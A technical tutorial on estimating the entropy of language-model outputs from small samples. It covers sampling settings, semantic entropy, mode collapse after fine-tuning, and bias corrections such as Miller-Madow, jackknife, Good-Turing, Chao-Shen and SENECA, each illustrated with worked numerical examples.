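# Estimating the entropy of a language model's outputs from samples: plug-in and Bayesian methods, and when the result can be trusted

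## What entropy measures in a language model's outputs

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his theory of communication, and ecologists later used it to measure species diversity. Researchers who study large language models use it in two main ways. If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same factual question, the high entropy is a warning that it may be making the answers up. If the entropy of a model's answers falls after further training, the training may have made the model less varied.

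Researchers can almost never compute this entropy exactly. They give the model the same prompt several times, often only ten, count how often each answer appears, and estimate the entropy from those counts. The estimate depends on which answers they count as different and how they treat possible answers that did not appear in the sample.

### The output distribution

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. The usual conversion rule, given in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), makes a token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature.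 A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a complete answer. The *output distribution* for a prompt is the set of these probabilities for every output the model could produce under fixed sampling settings. It is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count.

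The settings belong in the definition because they change the probabilities. In a toy example from the same tutorial, a customer-support program chooses among four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model's scores for them are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these scores, the program looks up the order with probability 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.453 at temperature 2.

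Most systems can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, describes the common methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops any token whose probability is less than a set fraction, such as 0.05, of the most probable token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. In the support example at temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 gives looking up the order a probability of 0.76 and escalating a probability of 0.24, so the program never asks for clarification.

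For top-p and min-p, the order in which the software applies temperature and truncation also matters. In the support example at temperature 0.5 with p = 0.9, applying temperature first leaves two actions, while truncating first leaves three.

Two laboratories can correctly report different entropies for the same model if they sample with different settings. In July 2026, La Rosa found default temperatures ranging from 0.6 for one of Meta's Llama models to 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. Researchers' settings also vary. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, while Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used temperature 1, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

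### Entropy and the effective number of outcomes

For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability of the outcome drawn. An outcome with probability 1 contributes nothing, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. A rare outcome has a large minus log probability but seldom occurs, so it adds little by itself, though a great many rare outcomes together can add a lot. Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

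A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A uniform choice among 20 answers has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.00 nats. Most people find these figures easier to interpret after taking the exponential, which turns 0.69 back into 2 and 3.00 back into 20. The exponential of the entropy is the *effective number of outcomes*, the number of equally likely outcomes that would give the same entropy. It can be far below the number of possible outcomes. If one of 20 answers has probability 0.9 and the other 19 share the rest equally, the effective number is 1.9.

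| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.69 | 2 |
| 20 equally likely answers | 3.00 | 20 |
| 20 answers, one of them with probability 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Support example, temperature 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Support example, temperature 1 | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Support example, temperature 2 | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| Support example, temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.55 | 1.7 |

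In this example, keeping only the top two actions at temperature 1 lowers the entropy almost as much as halving the temperature does.

Nonsense is very varied, so high entropy is not good in itself. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, six of thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on a multiple-choice test, mostly because their outputs hit the length limit or never reached an answer.

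### Strings, final answers and meanings

Entropy is computed over a set of possible outcomes, and there is more than one reasonable way to define the outcomes for text. The *outcome class* is the unit that the researcher counts. It may be the exact string of characters, the final answer, or the meaning. If twenty solutions to an arithmetic problem are all worded differently but give the answer 26, the entropy is high over strings and zero over final answers. If the researcher counts meanings, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same outcome. Coarser classes are also possible. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had a language model label stories by attributes such as location and genre, and computed an entropy for each attribute.

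An exact identity links the entropies over strings and meanings. Suppose that every string has one meaning. Then the probability of a string is the probability of its meaning multiplied by the probability of that particular wording given the meaning. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over draws gives

H(string) = H(meaning) + H(string given meaning).

The last term measures how much the wording varies once the meaning is fixed. It cannot be negative, so the entropy over meanings never exceeds the entropy over strings.

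Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France but words the answer in four equally likely ways. Its entropy over strings is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and its entropy over meanings is zero. If fine-tuning makes the model always use the same sentence, the string entropy falls to zero, but the model still gives the same answer. If the model had instead named four different cities with equal probability, each in one fixed sentence, its string entropy would also have started at 1.39 nats, but the fall to zero would mean that it had stopped giving three of its four answers.

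Real outputs usually vary in both wording and meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.943 nats over strings and 0.325 nats over meanings. The remaining 0.618 nats come from the choice between two ways of saying Paris.

For factual questions, it is usually best to count meanings, while for a poem the wording may matter most. The choice can also change the conclusion about a model. In the models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, variety of meaning fell during training while variety of vocabulary held steady or grew.

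### Grouping answers by two-way entailment

Counting meanings requires a rule for deciding when two strings mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues proposed two-way entailment, which treats two answers as equivalent if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. The word "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France, but as answers to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other.

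The procedure goes through the sampled answers one at a time. A classifier, which may be a small model trained for the task or a prompted general language model, checks whether the new answer and one member of each existing group entail each other. If they do, the answer joins that group. If no group matches, the answer starts a new one. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in its group, and the *semantic entropy* is the entropy of these sums.

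Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Two-way entailment can also be too strict even when the classifier works as intended. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Because the year does not imply the full date, the method split them into two meanings and treated the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) reports similar failures when two correct descriptions of heating ice present the facts in a different order. Such failures create too many groups and raise the measured entropy.

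### Fine-tuning and mode collapse

Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected body of material so that it follows instructions and gives useful replies. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Researchers often report *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few possibilities, after either kind of fine-tuning.

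*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher Janus (2022), made the worry widely known. Janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from work on generative adversarial networks, an older family of generative models, and compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a fine-tuned model, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the fine-tuned model replied nearly every time that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature did not restore the lost variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. Janus took this as evidence that fine-tuning had done something more complicated than lower the temperature.

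The original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Within two weeks, Janus's *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that attribution, though not the observations, because text-davinci-002 turned out not to be an RLHF model. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored highest. A follow-up from the company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that its answers did not concentrate on 97. Across four random-number prompts, it found no consistent tendency for the base model to have higher entropy. The test covered only a few prompts and models, and the same post acknowledges evidence that RLHF had lowered entropy in GPT-4. The results cast more doubt on RLHF as the specific cause than on the broader claim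 that fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs.

The discussion also included an example of why the outcome class matters. Janus had passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that its developers had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up describing a wedding party. A commenter on the follow-up pointed out that such a model might look normal token by token, since many different texts can lead to a wedding. In terms of the identity, H(string given meaning) stays high while the entropy over endings is close to zero.

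### What a sample of ten answers contains

Some commercial services return each answer with its *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that string. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, designed their methods to work without log-probabilities because some services return only the text.

With log-probabilities, a researcher who sees a string once knows how likely it was, although other wordings of the same meaning may still be unseen. With text alone, the researcher must estimate probabilities from counts, and small counts are poor evidence. In ten draws, an answer with probability 0.3 appears exactly once about 12% of the time, and an answer with probability 0.02 does so about 17% of the time, so a single appearance barely distinguishes them. Answers are also easily missed, since one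 with probability 0.05 is absent from ten draws about 60% of the time.

McCabe and colleagues call a sample size of ten typical in this field. Suppose someone asks a model ten times to suggest a pet for a small flat and groups the replies by meaning. Six replies suggest a cat, two a goldfish, one a hamster and one a canary. The sample has n = 10 draws in K = 4 distinct classes, with counts 6, 2, 1 and 1.

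A *singleton* is a class that appears exactly once, like the hamster and the canary here. A *coincidence* is a draw that repeats a class already seen. The number of coincidences is n − K, which here is six, with five repeats of the cat and one of the goldfish. If all ten replies had been different, there would have been no coincidences, and the counts alone would have set no upper limit on how many pets the model might suggest.

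The *missing mass* is the total probability of the classes that did not appear in the sample, and *coverage* is one minus the missing mass. Both depend on the model's true probabilities, so unlike singletons and coincidences, they can't be calculated from the sample counts. Suppose the sample contains only the cat, goldfish, hamster and canary, whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and six other pets share the remaining 0.2. The missing mass is then 0.2 and the coverage is 0.8. Some writers, including McCabe and colleagues, define coverage as the share of classes seen, which here is four out of ten, or 0.4. That share can differ widely from the coverage defined above, and it doesn't determine the missing mass.

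The entropy depends on how the missing mass is divided among unseen pets, as well as on its size. A single unseen pet with the whole 0.2 would contribute 0.32 nats, while a hundred sharing it equally would contribute 1.24. A calculation that treats the observed shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the true probabilities leaves out unseen pets, which is one reason it tends to underestimate the entropy.

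## Why observed frequencies give too low an entropy

The simplest way to estimate entropy from a sample is to use the observed shares in place of the unknown probabilities. If class i appears nᵢ times in n draws, its share is p̂ᵢ = nᵢ/n, and the *plug-in estimate* is

Ĥ = −Σ p̂ᵢ ln p̂ᵢ.

For the ten pet suggestions, with counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the four terms are 0.31, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.23. They add up to 1.09 nats, an effective number of 3.0 pets. McCabe and colleagues point out that researchers who compute semantic entropy from text alone use the same formula, with groups of outputs that share a meaning as the classes.

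### The best fit to the sample

Statisticians also call this the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the observed shares are the probabilities that make the sample most likely. Under probabilities pᵢ, a particular sequence of draws has log probability Σ nᵢ ln pᵢ. If the observed shares take the place of pᵢ, the log probability rises by nD, where

D = Σ p̂ᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so no other distribution fits the sample as well as the observed shares do.

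Suppose the pets have the true probabilities given earlier, with the six unseen ones sharing their 0.2 equally. The observed shares make the ten replies nearly eleven times as likely as these true probabilities do, partly because they give the six unseen pets no probability. Giving any to an unseen pet, such as a tortoise, would leave less for the pets that were seen and make the observed replies less likely.

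### Why the average is too low

The plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average unless the model always gives the same answer, though a single estimate can be too high. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the standard proof.

The function −x ln x is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function of a random quantity is at most the function of the average. Each share p̂ᵢ varies from sample to sample, but its average is the true pᵢ. The average of −p̂ᵢ ln p̂ᵢ is therefore at most −pᵢ ln pᵢ, and adding up the classes gives

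E[Ĥ] ≤ H,

where E stands for the average over all possible samples. The difference E[Ĥ] − H is the *bias* of the estimate.

Unseen classes are only part of the cause. In ten tosses of a fair coin, both sides appear 99.8% of the time, yet the plug-in estimate averages 0.64 nats, below the true entropy of 0.69. Most samples split 6–4 or more unevenly, and an uneven split has lower entropy than an even one. Grassberger's *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* notes that random fluctuations tend to make a distribution look less uniform than it is.

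The plug-in estimate also cannot exceed ln n, because a sample of n draws contains at most n distinct classes. With ten draws the limit is 2.30 nats, or ten effective outcomes, even if the model has a million equally likely answers.

### The size of the bias and the Miller-Madow correction

Splitting the logarithm in the plug-in formula gives

Ĥ = −Σ p̂ᵢ ln pᵢ − D.

The first term averages to the true entropy H because each p̂ᵢ averages to pᵢ. The bias is therefore minus the average of D, so the plug-in estimate is too low, on average, by the amount per draw that the observed shares overfit the sample.

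When the shares are close to the true probabilities, D is approximately Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/(2pᵢ). The average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so class i contributes (1 − pᵢ)/(2n). Adding up the S classes that have any probability gives

E[Ĥ] ≈ H − (S − 1)/(2n).

Miller published this result in 1955. It predicts a shortfall of 0.05 nats for ten tosses of a coin, which is about right. For the ten pets it predicts 0.45 nats. The actual shortfall is 0.44, because the true entropy is 1.69 and the plug-in estimate averages 1.25.

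The obvious remedy is to add (S − 1)/(2n) back. Researchers seldom know S, however. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the usual adaptation, which replaces S with the number of classes observed, K:

Ĥ(Miller-Madow) = Ĥ + (K − 1)/(2n).

On the pet sample, the *Miller-Madow correction* adds 3/20, or 0.15 nats, which raises the estimate from 1.09 to 1.24 nats and the effective number from 3.0 to 3.5. But ten draws from this distribution include only 4.6 of the ten pets on average, so the average correction is 0.18 nats, less than half of what is needed.

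The problem gets worse as the number of unseen classes grows. Since K cannot exceed n, the correction is always less than half a nat, but the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Coverage corrections try to account for the unseen classes more directly by estimating their total probability.

Adding more terms to the expansion doesn't solve the problem either. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) discusses the next term, which is (1 − Σ 1/pᵢ)/(12n²). With 100 draws, a single class with probability one in a million makes this term about −8.3 nats, although the class contributes only 0.00001 nats to the true entropy. The expansion is useful only when n is large enough for even the rare classes to appear often.

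### A thousand outputs and a hundred draws

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely outputs and a researcher draws 100. The true entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. The sample will contain about 95 distinct outputs, nearly all of them appearing only once.

| | Average (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| Plug-in estimate | 4.54 | 93 |
| Miller-Madow, using observed classes | 5.01 | 150 |
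| Jackknife | 5.47 | 240 |
| Ceiling for the plug-in estimate, ln 100 | 4.61 | 100 |

The plug-in estimate is just below its maximum possible value, so it mostly reflects the number of draws. Miller-Madow adds 0.47 nats, which still leaves the effective number of outputs at less than a sixth of its true value. Using the true number of outputs, S = 1,000, would add 5.00 nats and give 9.53, which is more than any distribution on 1,000 outputs can have. Miller's formula assumes that the observed shares are close to the true probabilities, but here an output with probability 0.001 has a share of either zero or at least 0.01.

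The jackknife, another general-purpose correction, recomputes the estimate with each draw left out in turn and uses the average change to extrapolate to a larger sample. It does somewhat better here, giving 1.35 nats on the pet sample.

Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, derived formulas for the bias of all three methods when the number of classes is comparable to or larger than the number of draws. When the classes are equally likely and there are very few draws per class, Miller-Madow recovers only half a nat of the shortfall and the jackknife recovers one nat. Paninski also showed that for any distribution the bias of the plug-in estimate lies between −ln(1 + (S − 1)/n) and zero. In this example the bias is −2.37 nats, close to the lower limit of −2.40.

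No correction can remove the bias for every distribution. Paninski pointed out that the average of any estimator over samples of n draws is a polynomial in the class probabilities, and entropy is not a polynomial. A method can only make the bias small for the distributions that matter, and doing so often makes the estimate vary more between samples.

### Why the error bars can be narrow and wrong

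If a model has a million equally likely answers, its entropy is 13.8 nats. A sample of ten answers will almost certainly contain no repeats, so the plug-in estimate will be 2.30 nats. Repeating the experiment five times will almost certainly give 2.30 every time, so the lack of spread in the estimates doesn't reveal that they are far too low.

This is an extreme case of a general result. Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001), in *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions*, proved that the variance of the plug-in estimate is at most (ln n)²/n, whatever the distribution. Replacing one draw with another lowers one count by one and raises another by one, and each change moves the estimate by at most (ln n)/n. A single draw therefore has little effect, and the fluctuations from different draws tend to cancel. Unlike this bound, the bias depends on the number of classes.

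In the example with 1,000 outputs, the plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 nats and falls between roughly 4.48 and 4.60 in 95% of repeated runs. The error of 2.37 nats is about eighty times that standard deviation. Drawing more samples does not reduce the error if the number of possible outputs grows in proportion. With 10,000 equally likely outputs and 1,000 draws, the estimate is still 2.37 nats too low on average, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.01, which makes the wrong answer look more precise. Paninski proved that if the number of draws per possible output stays bounded, the bias persists as draws and outputs both increase, while the variance shrinks towards zero.

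The *bootstrap*, a common way to get an interval from one sample, can be even more misleading. The researcher draws n items with replacement from the original sample, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The bootstrap treats the sample as the true distribution, so it cannot produce an unseen output, and each resample also misses some of the outputs that did appear. In the 1,000-output example, the resampled estimates centre on about 4.0 nats, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.9 to 4.1, which excludes both the original estimate of about 4.54 and the true value.

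*Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) shows a milder version of this effect. It estimates an upper bound of 1.201 bits per character on the entropy of Ukrainian text, but the 95% bootstrap interval, from 2,000 resamples of the experimental sessions, runs from 1.10 to 1.19, entirely below the estimate. The paper attributes the downward shift to the small sample.

Paninski found the same small spread and large bias in a simulated nerve cell with 1,024 possible firing patterns and 100 recordings per setting, close to the numbers in the example above. He concluded that estimates from earlier studies with about as many recordings as patterns, or fewer, were probably biased even if the studies had used Miller-Madow or the jackknife, and that many published error bars were probably too small. He recommended that authors report the number of draws and the number of possible classes, and that their intervals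 allow for bias as well as sampling error.

The problem also affects the small samples that researchers draw from language models. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) simulated samples of ten from 72 distributions with between 2 and 50 classes. When there were more classes than draws, the plug-in estimate tended to have low variance and high bias, while the methods with the least bias tended to have the most variance. Averaging over a thousand prompts would shrink the error bar on the mean further but would not reduce the bias. The bias also does not generally cancel when researchers subtract one model's entropy from another's, since it is usually larger for the model with more varied outputs.

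### When the plug-in estimate is good enough

The plug-in estimate works well when there are few classes and each appears many times. The customer-support program from the first section has four possible actions and, at temperature 1, a true entropy of 0.96 nats. With 500 draws, even the rarest action should appear about ten times. The bias is about −3/1,000, or −0.003 nats, and the standard deviation is about 0.03. An ordinary confidence interval is fine in this case, and the Miller-Madow correction makes almost no difference.

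Paninski compares n(ln S)² with S², where n is the number of draws and S is the number of classes. Sampling variation dominates the worst-case error when the first is much larger, and bias dominates when it is much smaller. The two quantities are equal at about eight draws for four classes and about 21,000 draws for 1,000 classes. This is only a rough guide, because he derived it for samples with many more draws than classes, and because entropy can be much easier to estimate when a few classes have most of the probability.

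A large Miller-Madow correction also suggests that the sample is too small, and applying it may not fix the estimate. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applies the correction to mutual information, a measure of dependence between two variables that combines several entropies. Plug-in estimates of mutual information are often too high, so the correction is subtracted. When the ratio of occupied cells to samples was below 0.05, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the 0.148-bit variation between random seeds, and the paper describes the plug-in estimate as reliable. When the ratio was above 0.3, the correction averaged 3.7 bits and lowered some estimates to as little as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

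A small correction is weaker evidence, because K counts only the classes that appeared. Suppose a model gives one of two common answers 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over a million unusual ones. The unusual answers contribute about 0.18 nats to the entropy, but about 60% of samples of fifty draws contain none of them and so look just like samples from a model with only two answers.

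## Estimating the probability of outputs not yet seen

The plug-in estimate gives unseen outputs no probability, but a sample contains some evidence about them. The next draw will probably belong to a new class if most of the classes in the sample appear only once, and probably won't if every class has appeared many times.

### The share of singletons

The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing mass is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of draws. The pet sample has two singletons, so its estimated missing mass is 2/10 = 0.2 and its estimated coverage is 0.8. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and notes that the estimate needs no assumption about the distribution.

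*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) derives the estimate by leaving out one draw at a time. This method compares each of the ten replies with the other nine and counts it as new if none of them contains the same pet. That happens exactly when the reply's pet is a singleton, so two of the ten replies count as new.

Each test compares one random draw with nine others, so the average of f₁/n is exactly the average missing mass after nine draws. A tenth draw cannot increase the missing mass, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. With the true pet probabilities given earlier, the estimate averages 0.253, while the missing mass after ten draws averages 0.237.

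By the same argument, the total probability of the classes that appear exactly k times is estimated as (k + 1) times the number of classes that appear k + 1 times, divided by n. With ten draws, this estimate can be badly wrong. No pet in the sample appears three times, so the formula assigns zero probability to the goldfish, which appears twice.

### How far off the estimate can be

The estimator has a small bias but a large random error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives an exact formula for the average squared error, which implies a typical error of about 0.19 for the pet distribution. The estimate of 0.2 in the example equals the true missing mass only by chance.

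A researcher can estimate a rough standard error from the sample without knowing the true probabilities. *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage* (2009) derives a large-sample variance from the number of singletons, f₁, and the number of *doubletons* (classes that appear exactly twice), f₂. The standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n. For the pets this is √4/10, or 0.2, which is as large as the estimate.

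Feldman and colleagues show that the estimate's average squared error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of draws, n, whatever the distribution. The missing mass also becomes more predictable as n grows. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an upper bound of e^(−n/100) on the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by 0.1 or more. This bound is below 0.00005 for 1,000 draws, but it is 0.90 for ten, which is almost uninformative.

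A small error can still be large relative to a small missing mass. In the earlier example, a million unusual answers share 1% of the model's probability. With fifty draws, the missing mass is almost exactly 0.01, but the Good-Turing estimate is usually zero or at least 0.02. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited draws.

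Sometimes only one kind of unseen output matters, such as unseen rodents. If the researcher chose the group in advance, counting only the singletons inside it works. The hamster is the only singleton rodent, so the estimated probability of an unseen rodent is 0.1. Choosing the group after looking at the sample is riskier. Feldman and colleagues construct a case in which the chosen group consists of the sample's singletons. This group contains no unseen outputs, so the right answer is zero, but the estimate is about 0.37.

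### The Chao-Shen estimator

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen used the Good-Turing estimate to correct entropy in 2003, for surveys of species. Their method has two steps.

It first multiplies every observed share by the estimated coverage, which leaves some probability for the unseen classes. On the pet sample, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08.

The second step uses a general technique from survey sampling, *Horvitz-Thompson weighting*. A class with probability p appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing its entropy term by that chance compensates, on average, for the samples that miss it. A pet with probability 0.08 has a 57% chance of appearing in ten draws, so when it does appear it counts about 1.8 times, once for itself and 0.8 times for similar pets that the sample missed. The complete formula is

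Ĥ(Chao-Shen) = −Σ Ĉp̂ᵢ ln(Ĉp̂ᵢ) / [1 − (1 − Ĉp̂ᵢ)ⁿ], with Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n.

| Pet | Observed share | Share after shrinking | Chance of appearing | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| Goldfish | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| Hamster | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| Canary | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The total is 1.42 nats, or 4.1 effective pets. That is higher than the plug-in estimate (1.09), Miller-Madow (1.24) and the jackknife (1.35), but still below the true entropy of 1.69. Most of the increase over the plug-in estimate comes from the weights. Weighting alone would raise the estimate to 1.37 nats, while shrinking alone would lower it to 1.05, because shrinking removes probability from the observed pets without giving it to any others.

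Horvitz-Thompson weighting is normally unbiased, but Arora and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for entropy, because each term in the sum contains an unknown log probability. Each output's chance of appearing in the sample also has to be estimated. The canary's true probability is 0.05, which gives it a 40% chance of appearing in ten draws, so its weight should have been 2.5.

The method also doesn't produce an explicit set of class probabilities, as Strimmer explains in *entropy.ChaoShen*, the documentation for a widely used implementation. The result is therefore not the entropy of any particular distribution, and a researcher has no list of estimated probabilities to check for plausibility.

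One draw can change the estimate a great deal. The estimate would have been 1.06 nats if the canary had been a third goldfish, and 1.84 nats if one of the goldfish had been a tortoise. The plug-in estimate would have changed less, to 0.90 and 1.23 nats respectively.

The method fails when every draw is a singleton, because the estimated coverage is then zero, every share shrinks to zero, and each term becomes zero divided by zero. McCabe and Huang report that the software library they used avoids this by subtracting one from the number of singletons. For ten different answers, this adjustment makes the coverage 0.1 and the entropy 4.82 nats, or about 120 effective answers. That entropy is a product of the adjustment, since any ten different answers would give it.

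At the other extreme, a sample with no singletons has an estimated coverage of one, which means an estimated missing mass of zero, so the method doesn't shrink the shares. The weights still raise the entropy estimate, from 0.95 to 1.03 nats for counts of 6, 2 and 2.

### Using the entailments between answers

McCabe and colleagues try to repair both failures for language models by using the text of the answers as well as the counts. They start by estimating how many meanings the model could produce. Because they define coverage as the share of classes seen, they divide the number of classes observed, K, by the Good-Turing coverage:

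Ŝ(GT) = Kn/(n − f₁).

For the pets this gives 4 × 10/8, or five. But Good-Turing estimates a share of probability, which equals the share of classes only if the seen and unseen classes have the same average probability. Unseen classes are usually rarer, so the formula tends to undercount them. Here it estimates one unseen pet, but there are six.

Their other estimate, from earlier work by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, uses a graph in which each answer is a node. A classifier gives the probability that one answer entails another, and the average over the two directions is the strength of the link between them. The estimate is

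U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the graph is connected. If the answers form perfectly separate groups, with full entailment inside each group and none between them, U equals the number of groups. With partial entailment it can fall between whole numbers. Two answers with a link of strength 0.5 count as 1.33 meanings, assuming that each fully entails itself.

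The *hybrid estimate* of the number of meanings is the larger of Ŝ(GT) and U, or just U when every answer is a singleton. McCabe and colleagues replace Ĉ in the Chao-Shen formula with K divided by this estimate. When Ŝ(GT) is larger, the result is the same as the Chao-Shen estimate, so the entropy estimate for the pet sample is 1.42 nats unless U exceeds five.

The graph prevents the division by zero, and it can add information when the boundaries between meanings are unclear. It is weaker evidence about unseen meanings because it contains only the answers in the sample. If the groups are perfectly separate, U equals the number of groups already observed.

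The hybrid can also overshoot when a very rare meaning appears early in the sample. McCabe and colleagues found three questions for which Google's Gemma-3-12B gave only two meanings in 100 answers, both within the first ten. The hybrid estimates were about ten times the reference values, which came from the model's log-probabilities. For a sample of ten answers with counts of 9 and 1, the Chao-Shen formula gives 0.53 nats, but if the rarer answer has a true probability of 0.005, the entropy is only 0.03 nats.

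### Solving for a consistent missing mass

SENECA, McCabe and Huang's method, replaces the share of singletons with a missing mass that agrees with its own expected value. Class i is absent from n draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the missing mass averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The method splits this sum into seen and unseen classes and fills in the unknown probabilities. If the missing mass is m, each seen class gets (1 − m) times its observed share, and v unseen classes divide m equally. SENECA then looks for the m that satisfies

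m = (1 − m) Σ p̂ᵢ[1 − (1 − m)p̂ᵢ]ⁿ + m(1 − m/v)ⁿ.

This equation is used because the missing mass is usually close to its average, so putting a good estimate into the formula for the average should return roughly the same value. The software solves the equation by repeated substitution and uses 1 − m as the coverage in a Chao-Shen-style formula. Because m no longer depends directly on the number of singletons, it can be below one when every draw is different and above zero when there are no singletons.

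The equation does require a value for v, the number of unseen classes. McCabe and Huang take it from a separate estimator of the total number of classes and report that their results change little when they switch estimators. On the pet sample, the missing mass depends heavily on v, but the entropy much less so:

| Assumed number of unseen pets | Missing mass | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.41 |
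| 6 (the true number) | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.71 |

The last row comes closest to the true entropy of 1.69, but it does so with a missing mass of 0.88, which makes little sense when six of the ten replies suggested a cat. The default estimator of the number of classes would give fewer classes than that row uses. For samples of ten that contain a singleton, it assumes that every class has a probability of at least 1/35, which limits the number of classes to 35.

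### How much is unseen and how widely it spreads

The number of singletons can indicate how much probability belongs to unseen outputs, but not how many outputs share it, and the entropy depends on both. Suppose we sample two models 100 times each. The first has 1,000 equally likely outputs. The second divides half of its probability equally among 250 outputs and the other half equally among a million. Both produce about 91 singletons and four or five doubletons on average, and the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability, about 0.91, is right for both. But the first model has an entropy of 6.91 nats, equivalent to 1,000 equally likely outputs, while the second has 10.36 nats, equivalent to about 32,000.

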